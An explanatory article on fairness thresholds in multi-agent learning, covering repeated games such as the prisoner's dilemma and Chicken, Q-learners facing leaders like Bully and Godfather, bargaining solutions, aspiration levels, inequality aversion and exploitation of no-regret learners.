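# Fairness Thresholds in Multi-Agent Learning

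## Repeated games, learning agents and stubborn opponents

A fairness threshold is the lowest average payoff that an agent will accept in a repeated interaction, even when accepting less would earn it more than holding out. The idea draws on game theory, the mathematical study of situations where each party's result depends on what the others do, and on multi-agent learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with programs that learn while the programs or people around them are also learning. An agent that always takes the best available deal is easy to exploit, because a stubborn opponent only has to make sure that no better deal is available. A threshold is one defence against such opponents, but whether it works, and how much payoff the agents lose when they disagree about what is fair, depends on the game and on how both sides learn.

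The games are small. Two agents, Row and Column, each choose an action without seeing the other's choice, and a table lists the numerical payoff each agent gets for every combination of actions. In a repeated game, the agents play the same game over many rounds, see each other's action after each round, and aim for a high average payoff over the long run.

### Two games

In the prisoner's dilemma each agent can cooperate or defect. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

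| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2001) used these payoffs, which remain a common choice. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025), for example, uses the same four numbers.

An agent's best response is the strategy that earns it the most given what the other agent does. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the best response is always to defect, since defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither agent gains by changing alone. The one-round prisoner's dilemma has exactly one Nash equilibrium, mutual defection. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome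 makes one agent better off without making the other worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto efficient, because both agents would get 3 instead of 1 if they both cooperated.

Chicken takes its name from a contest between two drivers heading straight for each other. Action 1 is to swerve and action 2 is to keep going. The payoffs here come from *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021).

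| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays 1** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 1 |
| **Row plays 2** | 1, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

In Chicken, the best response is to do the opposite of the other driver, so both outcomes in which only one agent swerves are Nash equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each agent swerves at random one time in three and averages a payoff of one third. This creates a difficulty that the one-round prisoner's dilemma lacks, because there are several stable outcomes and the two agents prefer different ones. Over many rounds, the agents can average 0.625 each by taking turns swerving, which is more than they get from the apparent compromise of both swerving every time.

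An agent's security value is the average payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other agent does. It is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, where the agent can guarantee it by defecting, and 0.25 in Chicken, where it can do so by swerving. An agent that always swerves for a driver who never does therefore gets exactly its security value, and the other driver gets the whole gain from their interaction.

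### What repetition makes possible

Repetition changes the prisoner's dilemma because agents can respond to past moves. Suppose both agents cooperate until one of them defects, and from then on both defect forever. Game theorists express patience as a discount factor δ, the weight an agent gives to a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. Cooperating gives each agent 3 a round. Defecting gives 5 once and 1 in every later round, a weighted average of 5(1 − δ) + δ, or 5 − 4δ. This is at most 3 when δ is at least one half, so an agent that patient gains nothing by defecting.

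The folk theorem, so called because it circulated among game theorists in the 1950s before anyone published it, generalises this. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) give the classical version in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. It covers any combination of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives every agent more than the lowest payoff the others can hold it to (in a two-agent game, its security value). For each such combination, some Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game delivers exactly those payoffs if the agents are patient enough.

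The proof is short. The agents play a pattern of actions that produces the target payoffs. If one agent deviates, the other switches permanently to the actions that hold the deviator down to its security value. A patient agent will not deviate, because the permanent loss outweighs the one-time gain.

But punishing can hurt the punisher too, so an agent might not carry out the threat. In Chicken the punishment is to keep going, and the punisher gets 0 if the other driver also keeps going. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that in two-agent games the theorem holds even if every threat must be worth carrying out. After any deviation, both agents punish each other for a set number of rounds and then return to the pattern. In the prisoner's dilemma, the theorem fails if the agents know which round is last. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both agents defect. They then have nothing to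 lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

The theorem allows too many outcomes, including very unequal ones. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation at 3 each is an equilibrium, but Column can also cooperate in every round while Row defects in every second one. Row then averages 4 and Column 1.5, and Column accepts this because the alternative is permanent punishment at 1. This arrangement requires more patience than the equal one (a discount factor of about 0.84 instead of 0.5), but nothing else. In Chicken, the agents can divide 1.25 a round in any way that leaves each of them above 0.25, such as 0.625 each, or 0.3 for one and 0.95 for the other.

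Theory alone does not settle whether cooperation will be equal or lopsided. Crandall (2014), in *Robust Learning for Repeated Stochastic Games via Meta-Gaming*, concludes that assuming rational opponents and computing an equilibrium is not enough to determine how an agent should play. Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014), in *Learning in Repeated Games*, make much the same point about using analysis to decide how to treat an unknown partner. Knowing what outcome two agents will reach requires looking at how they learn.

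### How a payoff-seeking learner works

Q-learning is the textbook case. The learner keeps a table with one number, a Q-value, for each action in each situation it can tell apart. The number is a running estimate of what that action will earn, later rounds included. Every round then has the same steps:

1. The learner picks the action with the highest estimate for the current situation. With a small probability, often one in ten, it picks at random instead, so that it keeps testing its estimates.
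2. It receives a payoff r and finds itself in a new situation.
3. It moves the estimate for the action it took a little way towards what happened.

The third step follows the formula

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

where s is the old situation, a the action and s′ the new situation. The learning rate α fixes how far the estimate moves, the discount factor γ fixes how much later rounds count, and the last term is the highest estimate available in the new situation. Nothing in the rule refers to another agent. As far as the learner is concerned, the opponent is part of the weather.

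Such a learner can end up giving way in Chicken to an opponent that always plays action 2. In a simple example, the learner has no memory, ignores later rounds (γ = 0), learns at a rate of 0.1 and starts with an estimate of 0.5 for both actions. If it tries action 2 first, both drivers keep going, the payoff is 0, and its estimate for action 2 drops to 0.45. Action 1 now looks better, so the learner swerves and gets 0.25, which lowers that estimate from 0.5 to 0.475. It switches between the two actions for a while as both estimates fall. The estimate for action 1 can never drop below 0.25, but the estimate for action 2 is down to about 0.24 after seven tries. From then on the learner swerves, earning 0.25 while its opponent earns 1, except in its occasional random experiments with action 2, which earn it 0.

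The agent has learned successfully, since Q-learning provably finds the best response to an opponent that never changes, and here that response is to swerve. Researchers usually measure such success by regret, the gap between a stated benchmark and what the agent earned. With a benchmark of μ per round, regret over T rounds is Tμ minus the sum of the agent's payoffs. The average gap per round shrinks to zero if regret grows more slowly than T, but not if regret is linear, meaning that it grows in proportion to T.

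How much regret a learner has depends on the benchmark. No strategy can earn more than 0.25 a round against the driver who never swerves, so measured against that maximum, the learner has almost no regret beyond what it loses while experimenting. Measured against the 0.625 that taking turns would bring, it falls short by 0.375 every round. Another common benchmark, the best single action in hindsight, is flawed because it holds the opponent's moves fixed. Suppose an agent spends 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma cooperating with a partner who returns cooperation. Its regret on this measure is 200, since defecting against the same moves would have earned 5 a round instead of 3, even though the partner would have responded to defection with different moves.

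When both agents are learning, the guarantee about unchanging opponents no longer applies. Littman and Stone paired two memoryless Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma and found that they averaged about 1.18, barely above the payoff for mutual defection. That result does not hold for all Q-learners. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) gave both learners a memory of the previous round and let them experiment indefinitely. Such a pair keeps moving between combinations of strategies, and the payoffs and the learners' settings determine whether it spends most of its time cooperating or defecting. A combination lasts until random experiments reverse the order of a learner's estimated values for cooperating and defecting, which is less likely when the gap between those estimates is wide. Meylahn and Schäfer based a prediction rule on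 that gap, and it sorted their simulations well, scoring between 0.85 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

### Leaders and followers

Littman and Stone classed agents such as the Q-learner as followers. A follower learns a best response to the other agent's strategy, assuming that its own behaviour does not affect that strategy. A leader keeps to a fixed strategy so that the other agent adapts to it. They described two leaders, Bully and Godfather.

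Bully computes a follower's best response to each of its actions, then always plays the action that gives it the highest payoff given that response. In Chicken, a follower responds to action 1 with action 2, giving Bully 0.25, and to action 2 with action 1, giving Bully 1. Bully therefore always plays action 2 and never swerves. It is the stubborn opponent that the Q-learner faced above. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation leads Bully to always defect, but it gains almost nothing because the follower also defects.

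Godfather is a strategy that looks for a pair of actions that would give both agents more than their security values. It offers this pair by playing its half in the first round. If the other agent plays its half too, Godfather repeats the offer in the next round. If not, Godfather uses the next round to hold the other agent to its security value. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other agent's last move.

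Littman and Stone ran both leaders against a Q-learner with no memory and against one that remembered its own previous action. Each run lasted 30,000 rounds, and they averaged payoffs over the last 5,000 rounds and then over 100 runs. In their version of Chicken, each player got 3 if both swerved and 1 if they crashed. If only one swerved, that player got 1.5 and the other got 3.5. The table gives the average payoff of the strategy named on the left.

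| Strategy | Prisoner's dilemma, learner without memory | Prisoner's dilemma, learner with memory | Chicken, learner without memory | Chicken, learner with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner without memory | 1.18 | 1.17 | 2.45 | 2.39 |
| Q-learner with memory | 1.16 | 1.20 | 2.54 | 2.87 |
| Bully | 1.20 | 1.20 | 3.38 | 3.37 |
| Godfather | 1.38 | 2.95 | 2.85 | 2.95 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, Godfather gets close to full cooperation only from the learner with memory. Its threat does not work on a follower that cannot connect the punishment with what it did a round earlier. In Chicken, Godfather does respectably but Bully does better, because the follower's best response to pure stubbornness is to give way. The same learner ends up with a roughly equal or a lopsided outcome depending on which leader it meets.

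Godfather's one-round punishment can also fail to deter a follower. With the Chicken payoffs of 0.5, 0.25, 1 and 0, a follower can refuse the offer of mutual swerving and drive straight for 1, swerve during the punishment round for 0.25, and repeat. Both it and Godfather then average 0.625, more than the 0.5 each would get from mutual swerving. *Leading Best-Response Strategies in Repeated Games*, a set of slides by Stone and Littman on the same work, extends Godfather to targets of this kind, in which the agents play two pairs of actions in a fixed sequence under threat of punishment. In a symmetric game, simply alternating between the two pairs is enough.

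All of this assumes that one agent follows the other's lead. Two Bullies in Chicken crash in every round, whereas two Godfathers cooperate, so Littman and Stone thought Godfather might be the safer choice even in Chicken. They also saw that an agent in this game benefits from seeming unable to learn, since an opponent who believes this will eventually back down. Two clever agents can then each wait for the other to learn first. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues saw something similar with S++, an algorithm that switches among leader and follower strategies. Paired with a copy of itself in Chicken, it spent the opening rounds trying to bully. The two copies began to learn mutual swerving only when both found that bullying did not work, sometimes after more than 50 rounds.

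A plain follower cannot refuse Bully's offer because it has no rule about which offers to refuse. With such a rule, it could answer action 2 with action 2. This would lower its own payoff by 0.25 a round and Bully's by 1, making Bully a poor strategy to choose.

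## What a fairness standard and a fairness threshold are

A follower that can refuse Bully's offer needs a way to tell a good offer from a bad one. A fairness standard is a rule that determines which division of the gains from cooperation counts as fair, so it covers both agents. A fairness threshold is a single number for one agent, usually its own share under its fairness standard, though a designer can set it lower.

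### Four fairness standards

Economists call such rules bargaining solutions and have studied them since John Nash's work of 1950. A bargaining problem consists of the pairs of average payoffs (u₁, u₂) that two agents can reach together, plus a disagreement point (d₁, d₂), the pair of payoffs they get without an agreement. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, sets out the main rules formally. Each rule picks a Pareto efficient outcome that leaves neither agent below its disagreement payoff.

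- The Nash rule maximises the product of the two gains, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).
- The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, from 1975, starts from the most that each agent could get, m₁ and m₂, if the other got no less than its disagreement payoff. It then picks the best outcome at which the actual gains are in the same proportion as these maximum gains: (u₁ − d₁)/(u₂ − d₂) = (m₁ − d₁)/(m₂ − d₂).
- The egalitarian rule, which goes back to Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, maximises the smaller of the two gains, min(u₁ − d₁, u₂ − d₂).
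- The utilitarian rule maximises the sum, u₁ + u₂.

The rules can give quite different results in a lopsided game. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses one in which two agents want to choose the same composer but have different favourites.

| | Column picks Bach | Column picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Row picks Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
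| **Row picks Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Agents who fail to match get nothing, so the natural disagreement point is (0, 0). The agents can also mix the two good outcomes by taking turns or tossing a coin both can see. If they choose Bach a fraction p of the time, Row averages 2 + 2p and Column averages 2 − p. Every efficient outcome has this form, so each rule only has to specify p.

The utilitarian sum is 4 + p, which is largest at p = 1, so the agents always choose Bach and get (4, 1). The egalitarian rule maximizes the smaller payoff, which is Column's 2 − p. This is largest at p = 0, where the agents get (2, 2). The Nash product is (2 + 2p)(2 − p) = 4 + 2p − 2p². It peaks at p = 1/2, where the payoffs are (3, 1.5) and the product is 4.5, compared with 4 at p = 0 and p = 1. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule makes payoffs proportional to the most each agent could get, which is 4 for Row and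 2 for Column, so Row must get twice as much as Column. This also happens at p = 1/2.

Each of these outcomes is supported by a respectable principle, but a fairness standard still rules out some demands. Stastny and colleagues describe a coordination game whose two good outcomes have payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second agent prefers (1, 11), but no impartial rule (one that ignores which agent is which) ranks it above (15, 10), because it has a lower total, is more unequal and leaves the worse-off agent with less.

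The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules agree in the Bach or Stravinsky game only by coincidence. Suppose Row's payoff from matching on Bach rises from 4 to 6. The Nash outcome becomes (5, 1.25), so Column loses 0.25. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule the outcome is about (4.29, 1.43), so Column loses less. The egalitarian outcome stays at (2, 2). Stastny and colleagues say that both the Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules protect an agent from losing when another agent's options improve, but the example shows that the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule does not. It has only the weaker property that an agent does not lose when its own options improve.

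The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also has an oddity, which is that forbidding outcomes it would not have picked can change the one it picks. With the original payoffs, forbidding every outcome that gives Row more than 3 raises Column's payoff from 1.5 to about 1.71, because it lowers the most that Row could get. The same restriction leaves the Nash outcome unchanged.

Besides these four rules, Rachmilevitch also discusses the equal-loss rule, under which both agents fall short of their best possible payoff by the same amount. In the original game, each gives up about 0.67, for an outcome of about (3.33, 1.33). Equal gains and equal sacrifices are both reasonable ideas of fairness, but they lead to different outcomes.

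### The baseline for gains

A disagreement point of (0, 0) is natural for a single deal, but agents in a repeated game keep playing whether or not they agree. Work on learning agents therefore usually measures gains from the agents' security values. *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2019) uses this baseline, as do DiGiovanni and Tewari. The egalitarian bargaining solution applies the egalitarian rule with this baseline, choosing the feasible outcome that maximizes the smaller of the two gains over the security values.

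In Chicken, taking turns gives each driver 0.625 on average, which is 0.375 more than its security value. No other arrangement gives both drivers more, so 0.625 each is the egalitarian bargaining solution. The drivers don't need threats to keep taking turns, because the one whose turn it is to swerve would drop from 0.25 to 0 by going straight, and the other would drop from 1 to 0.5 by swerving.

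Since Chicken is symmetric between the two drivers, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules also give 0.625 each. The utilitarian rule doesn't favor any division of 1.25, because they all have the same sum. That includes the division Bully gets against a follower, 1 for Bully and 0.25 for the follower, so a purely utilitarian agent has no reason to object to Bully in this game.

In the Bach or Stravinsky game, Row can guarantee itself 4/3 by playing Bach with probability 1/3, and Column can guarantee itself 2/3 by playing Bach with probability 2/3. Using these payoffs as the baseline favours Row, whose guaranteed payoff is higher, and moves the egalitarian outcome from (2, 2) to (22/9, 16/9), or about (2.44, 1.78). Each agent then gains 10/9 over its baseline. The other three outcomes do not change.

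The utilitarian rule also needs a baseline, although its formula doesn't include one. Tossou and colleagues describe a game much like the prisoner's dilemma in which both agents have a security value of 0.3. The outcome with the largest total gives one agent 1.8 and the other 0.1. Without the requirement that nobody falls below the baseline, the second agent would have to accept a third of what it could get without cooperation. The egalitarian bargaining solution in that game gives both agents more than 0.9.

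### Comparing payoffs between agents

The egalitarian and utilitarian rules compare the two agents' payoffs, which makes sense only if the payoffs are on the same scale. Multiplying all of Column's payoffs in the Bach or Stravinsky game by two or three, while leaving Row's alone, doesn't change how Column ranks its options, so Column would make the same choices as before, even between gambles. The table shows the outcome of each rule, with failure to match as the disagreement point.

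| Column's payoffs | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | Always Bach | Always Stravinsky | Half and half |
| Doubled | No preference | Half and half | Half and half |
| Tripled | Always Stravinsky | Bach four times in five | Half and half |

Doubling Column's payoffs makes the game symmetric, and a coin toss then satisfies every rule. Tripling them instead reverses the utilitarian choice. The Nash choice stays the same, because multiplying one player's gains by a constant multiplies every product of gains by that constant, so the same outcome still has the largest product. The Kalai-Smorodinsky choice also stays the same, because the constant appears on both sides of the formula and cancels.

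Rachmilevitch describes two ways to interpret payoffs. They may represent only each agent's own preferences, in which case their scale is arbitrary and adding two agents' payoffs is meaningless. Or they may measure something the agents have in common, such as how much money each would pay for a share of a pie. Saying that two agents gain equally is meaningful only under the second interpretation.

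A learning agent's payoff is a number chosen by a programmer. Doubling all of a Q-learner's rewards does not change the behaviour it learns, so the right scale for comparing its payoffs with another agent's cannot be determined from how it plays. The egalitarian rule is easy to defend when both payoffs are sums of money. Otherwise, someone must first decide how to convert one agent's payoffs into the other's units, and a designer who wants a high threshold has an interest in which conversion is chosen.

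For two agents, the Nash rule is arguably the compromise between the utilitarian and egalitarian rules. Rachmilevitch cites an earlier result that it always gives each agent at least the smaller of its utilitarian and egalitarian payoffs. It is the only rule that does so among those that are independent of payoff scale and vary continuously with the problem. With three or more agents, no rule that is independent of payoff scale can guarantee this.

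### The fairness threshold

*Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* builds the threshold into the definition of a follower. Suppose that from round T₀ onwards the other agent keeps to a fixed strategy, which may depend on the last few rounds. The best response to that strategy earns some average payoff v. A follower with threshold V must learn such a response whenever v is at least V. More exactly, with probability at least 1 − δ its regret after T rounds, measured against v, is no more than

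C₁T₀ + C₂D √(S A T log(T/δ))

where S is the number of situations the follower can tell apart, A is its number of actions, D reflects how many rounds it takes to get from one situation to another, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Apart from the logarithm, the bound grows with the square root of T, so the average gap per round shrinks to zero. If v is below V, the definition requires nothing. The follower may crash, insist on a fair arrangement or play at random.

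A follower with V = 0 is unconditional. It accepts every offer, because payoffs in this model lie between 0 and 1. DiGiovanni and Tewari contrast this with a conditional follower, whose V is its share of the egalitarian bargaining solution (or of the closest outcome to it that a punishment of limited length can enforce). They analyse only these two cases, but the definition allows any V in between. In Chicken, a driver with V = 0.5 would accept an outcome that gives it 0.5 and the other driver 0.75, but refuse one that gives it 0.3 and the other driver 0.95.

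Three opponents in the game of Chicken illustrate how the threshold works. The best response to a driver who never swerves earns 0.25. The best response to a driver who takes turns on a fixed schedule earns 0.625. A third driver copies the follower's last move, and the best response is to alternate between swerving and going straight, which also earns 0.625. An unconditional follower learns the best response to all three. A conditional follower with V = 0.625 learns it against the second and third drivers, but need not learn it against the first, because 0.25 is below V.

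V applies to v, the best payoff the other agent's strategy makes available, not to what the follower has earned so far. A follower still learning how the copycat behaves may earn well under 0.625 for a while, and this is no reason to refuse. In practice an agent has to estimate v, so the algorithm that DiGiovanni and Tewari built on this definition leaves a margin for slow learning before it treats low payoffs as a sign of exploitation.

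### Security values and outside options

A threshold has an effect only if it is higher than the agent's security value, which is the payoff the agent can guarantee by itself. The agent's best response to any fixed strategy is worth at least its security value, so every offer passes a threshold at or below that value. In Chicken, for example, a follower with V = 0.25 behaves the same as one with V = 0. Holding to a threshold above the security value can reduce the agent's payoff.

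Some authors describe the weaker guarantee as protection from exploitation. In *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, Crandall and Goodrich (2008) want an algorithm to be "secure", meaning that it avoids exploitation by hostile agents. An algorithm passes their formal test if its average payoff is eventually close to or above its security value, which they limit to what it can guarantee with a single action. A driver who always swerves against Bully passes by earning 0.25 a round.

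An outside option is the payoff an agent can get by leaving. If Row could leave the game of Chicken for an empty road worth 0.4 a round, it would turn down Bully's 0.25 because 0.4 is more, without any notion of fairness. A fairness threshold makes an agent refuse an offer even when it has no better alternative. The two can interact because an outside option may serve as the disagreement point. A better outside option then raises the share that the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky or egalitarian rule gives the agent.

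### Aspiration levels

Another kind of threshold changes with experience. Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998), in *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, modelled players who "satisfice", Herbert Simon's word for settling on whatever is good enough. Each player has an aspiration, which is the payoff it regards as good enough. It considers changing its action only when its last payoff fell short of this, and the size of the shortfall affects how likely it is to change. The aspiration drifts towards the payoffs the player receives, with an occasional random disturbance. Karandikar and colleagues proved that two such players cooperate most of the time in games including the prisoner's dilemma, as long as aspirations move slowly enough and disturbances are rare.

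Stimpson and Goodrich (2003), in *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma*, extended the method to more agents and more actions. Their version always abandons a disappointing action and picks the next one at random from the full list (so it may pick the same one again). After each round it updates the aspiration:

new aspiration = λ × old aspiration + (1 − λ) × payoff

where λ is just below 1, for example 0.99. They tested it in a game where each agent divides some units between itself and the group. Full contribution by everyone pays 1 each, and no contribution by anyone pays 0. With two agents, the aspirations start too high for any outcome to satisfy both, then sink together, and the first outcome that satisfies both is usually full contribution.

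An aspiration and a fairness threshold both make an agent turn away from payoffs it finds too low, but an aspiration falls if the other side does not budge. Suppose a driver of Stimpson and Goodrich's type plays Chicken against Bully, which never swerves, with an aspiration of 0.625 and λ = 0.99. While the driver is dissatisfied, it picks at random, getting 0.25 when it swerves and 0 when it does not, an average of 0.125. Its aspiration sinks towards that average and passes 0.25 after about 140 rounds. The next time it swerves, 0.25 satisfies it, and it keeps swerving forever. A fixed threshold of 0.625 would not fall, however long Bully held out.

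Lowering aspirations is sometimes sensible. Against agents who contribute nothing, Stimpson and Goodrich's learner lowers its aspiration until it is very likely to stop contributing too. In the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, giving up on a defector means defecting, but in Chicken it means swerving, which rewards the other driver.

Aspirations also require much less information than the egalitarian rule. Crandall and Goodrich describe the aspiration as a weighted average of the agent's past payoffs, and their agents do not see what the others do or earn. Such an agent could not work out its egalitarian share, which depends on the other agent's payoffs. DiGiovanni and Tewari assume that both agents know the whole payoff table.

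### Dislike of inequality

An agent may also refuse unequal offers because it dislikes inequality as such. The standard model comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. For two agents with material payoffs xᵢ and xⱼ, agent i's utility is

uᵢ = xᵢ − a max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − b max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

The number a measures how much an agent minds being behind, and b measures how much it minds being ahead. *Fairness in multi-agent systems* (de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck, 2008) explains that b lies between 0 and 1, since an agent with b above 1 would throw away its own money to reduce its lead. Experiments suggest that people mind being behind more than being ahead, so a is normally larger than b.

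The usual setting for this model is the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, offers the other, the responder, a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise both get nothing, and there is no second round. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, and a proposer who knows this should offer the smallest amount possible. In experiments, however, people often reject low offers.

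The model turns a into a rejection threshold. Let the sum be 1 and the offer x, less than one half. A responder who accepts gets x while the proposer gets 1 − x, so it is behind by 1 − 2x and its utility is x − a(1 − 2x). Rejecting leaves both with nothing, which has a utility of 0. The responder accepts if

x − a(1 − 2x) ≥ 0, that is, x(1 + 2a) ≥ a, that is, x ≥ a/(1 + 2a).

The threshold is zero when a = 0 and one third when a = 1, so a responder with a = 1 rejects an offer of 20 out of 100. The threshold never exceeds one half, however large a becomes. A proposer with b above one half voluntarily offers an equal split, while one with a smaller b offers only the minimum the responder will accept. The threshold is lower with more players. When n players each take a share in turn, de Jong and colleagues find that the worst-off player needs at least a/(an + n − 1) of the total, or about 16%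 for three players and a = 0.6.

This responder and a conditional follower may reject the same offer, but the conditional follower still values the payoff it refuses. The responder values the outcome at less than zero, so it loses nothing by rejecting the offer and would do the same if nobody found out.

The two also differ when agents meet repeatedly. One example is the game of Chicken with both drivers' payoffs replaced by Fehr and Schmidt's utilities for a = 1 and b = 0.

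| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays 1** | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, 1 |
| **Row plays 2** | 1, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each driver now does best to keep going whatever the other does, so Bully gains nothing by refusing to swerve, but the only one-round equilibrium between two such drivers is a crash. Taking turns is also worth much less. Each driver gets −0.5 when it swerves and 1 when it keeps going, an average of 0.25, because unfairness lowers its payoff in the rounds when it swerves, even though its turn will come. A fairness threshold applies to long-run averages and doesn't change the payoffs, so taking turns is still worth 0.625.

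The parameter a may also not measure fairness. In *Social preferences or moral concerns*, Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025) let a responder choose its rejection threshold as a strategy, and they combine Fehr and Schmidt's terms with a moral motive, which considers what would happen if everyone behaved the same way. A positive threshold is optimal only for a responder with a positive a. They call this spite, because in their setting minding being behind is equivalent to wanting the other to have less. The moral motive cannot produce rejections by itself, but it raises the thresholds of responders who already have some spite. When they fitted the model to experimental data, it predicted positive thresholds for two kinds of people, those who give away nothing when free to divide money as they like and those who give away a substantial share.

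### Exploitation

Suppose an agent's fairness standard assigns f₁ to it and f₂ to the other agent. The agent is exploited if it gets less than f₁ while the other gets more than f₂. In Chicken, the egalitarian standard assigns 0.625 to each agent, so Bully exploits its follower when Bully gets 1 and the follower gets 0.25. Whether an outcome counts as exploitation depends on whose standard is applied. Suppose the two agents in the Bach or Stravinsky game toss a coin, which gives expected payoffs of 3 to Row and 1.5 to Column. If Column is egalitarian and Row believes in the Nash rule, Column is exploited by its own standard but not by Row's.

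When both agents do badly, neither is exploiting the other. Two drivers who never swerve in Chicken are in a deadlock, and so are two defectors in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent in Chicken can therefore escape exploitation by crashing into Bully, which leaves both with nothing. Avoiding exploitation is thus a poor indicator of an agent's payoff.

Mistakes are harder to classify. Suppose Column takes turns on a fixed schedule and Row, which has not noticed the pattern, swerves every time. Row averages 0.375 and Column 0.75. The definition counts this as exploitation, although Column is offering a perfectly fair arrangement and Row could average 0.625 by learning the schedule. Row should learn the schedule rather than refuse, because the follower's threshold applies to the best payoff available, and 0.625 satisfies it.

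DiGiovanni and Tewari use the same logic in their formal test, judging the opponent's strategy by the best response to it. The test covers fixed strategies that prevent the agent from getting close to V and would earn the opponent more than its egalitarian share if the agent played safe. The driver who never swerves uses such a strategy. An algorithm is non-exploitable if every such opponent has linear regret against any benchmark above that share, so the opponent cannot keep its average above the share in the long run.

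A fairness threshold protects only the agent that has it, and that agent may exploit one that has none. For example, another of DiGiovanni and Tewari's opponents in Chicken plays the best response to the other driver's past moves, whatever payoff this brings. DiGiovanni and Tewari want their own algorithm to drive straight against this opponent and get 1 a round.

An unequal offer can be better for both agents than any equal one. Suppose two agents can reach (0.5, 1) or (0.4, 0.4), and get nothing if they disagree. The egalitarian rule picks (0.5, 1) because the smaller gain is 0.5, compared with 0.4 under the equal offer. The first agent gets exactly what its standard assigns, so it has no ground for refusing, even though the other gets twice as much. In the first agent's position, an agent with Fehr and Schmidt's utility would prefer (0.4, 0.4) if a is above 0.2, and would prefer nothing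 to (0.5, 1) if a is above 1.

Tossou and colleagues include this tolerance of inequality in their definition. Their solution first maximizes the smaller gain and then the larger one, so (0.5, 1) ranks above (0.5, 0.5). This is awkward for agents that have to learn the payoffs as they play, because two almost identical games can have solutions such as (0.5, 1) and (0.501, 0.501). A tiny error about the payoffs can then change the second agent's fair share by nearly half.

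## Why refusing a profitable offer can pay

A driver who answers Bully by going straight gives up 0.25 a round. The argument for doing it anyway is that once opponents know a driver habitually refuses, different strategies become worth using against that driver. For an agent called Row facing an agent called Column, the argument has four steps.

1. Column chooses its strategy in view of how Row will respond.
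2. If Row accepts anything above its security value, Column's best choice leaves Row at about that value.
3. If Row refuses everything below a threshold V, and Column knows or learns this, Column's best choice is to give Row V, provided V is enforceable.
4. Row therefore ends up with more than it would by accepting everything.

The first step is most plausible when people choose the programs that play for them. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) modelled users whose learning agents play a repeated game for them, and found that users generally have an incentive to misreport their parameters to their own agents, because what they report affects the outcome the agents reach. A user who reasons this way will also consider how the other side's agent responds.

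### What an agent that accepts everything can expect

Theorems support the second step for no-regret learners, whose regret against the best single action in hindsight grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The benchmark for their opponents is the Stackelberg value, the most a leader can average by committing to one action, or one random mix of actions, when the follower plays its best response. In Chicken this value is 1, the payoff Bully gets from a follower.

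Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that a leader can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, as long as none of the learner's actions is redundant. The leader plays its Stackelberg strategy in every round, adjusted slightly so that the intended response is strictly the learner's best. Any other response then gives the learner a payoff lower by at least a fixed amount, so a no-regret learner can choose one only in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero.

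A leader can do even better against some learners. Many standard algorithms mostly play whichever action would have earned the most in total over all past rounds. Deng and colleagues used a game like this one, with the leader's payoff listed first.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Leader plays Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

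The leader's Stackelberg value here is 0. Suppose instead that it plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500. After the first half, the learner's totals are 5 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right, so it has been playing Left. Five rounds of Bottom erase Left's lead, and the learner moves to Right. Middle would now earn it 1 a round, but Middle's total starts at −500 and reaches zero only at the end. The leader collects 2 a round for almost the whole second half, an average of nearly 1 over the game. The learner earns about 0 and has almost no regret, because no single action would have earned more over the 1,000 rounds.

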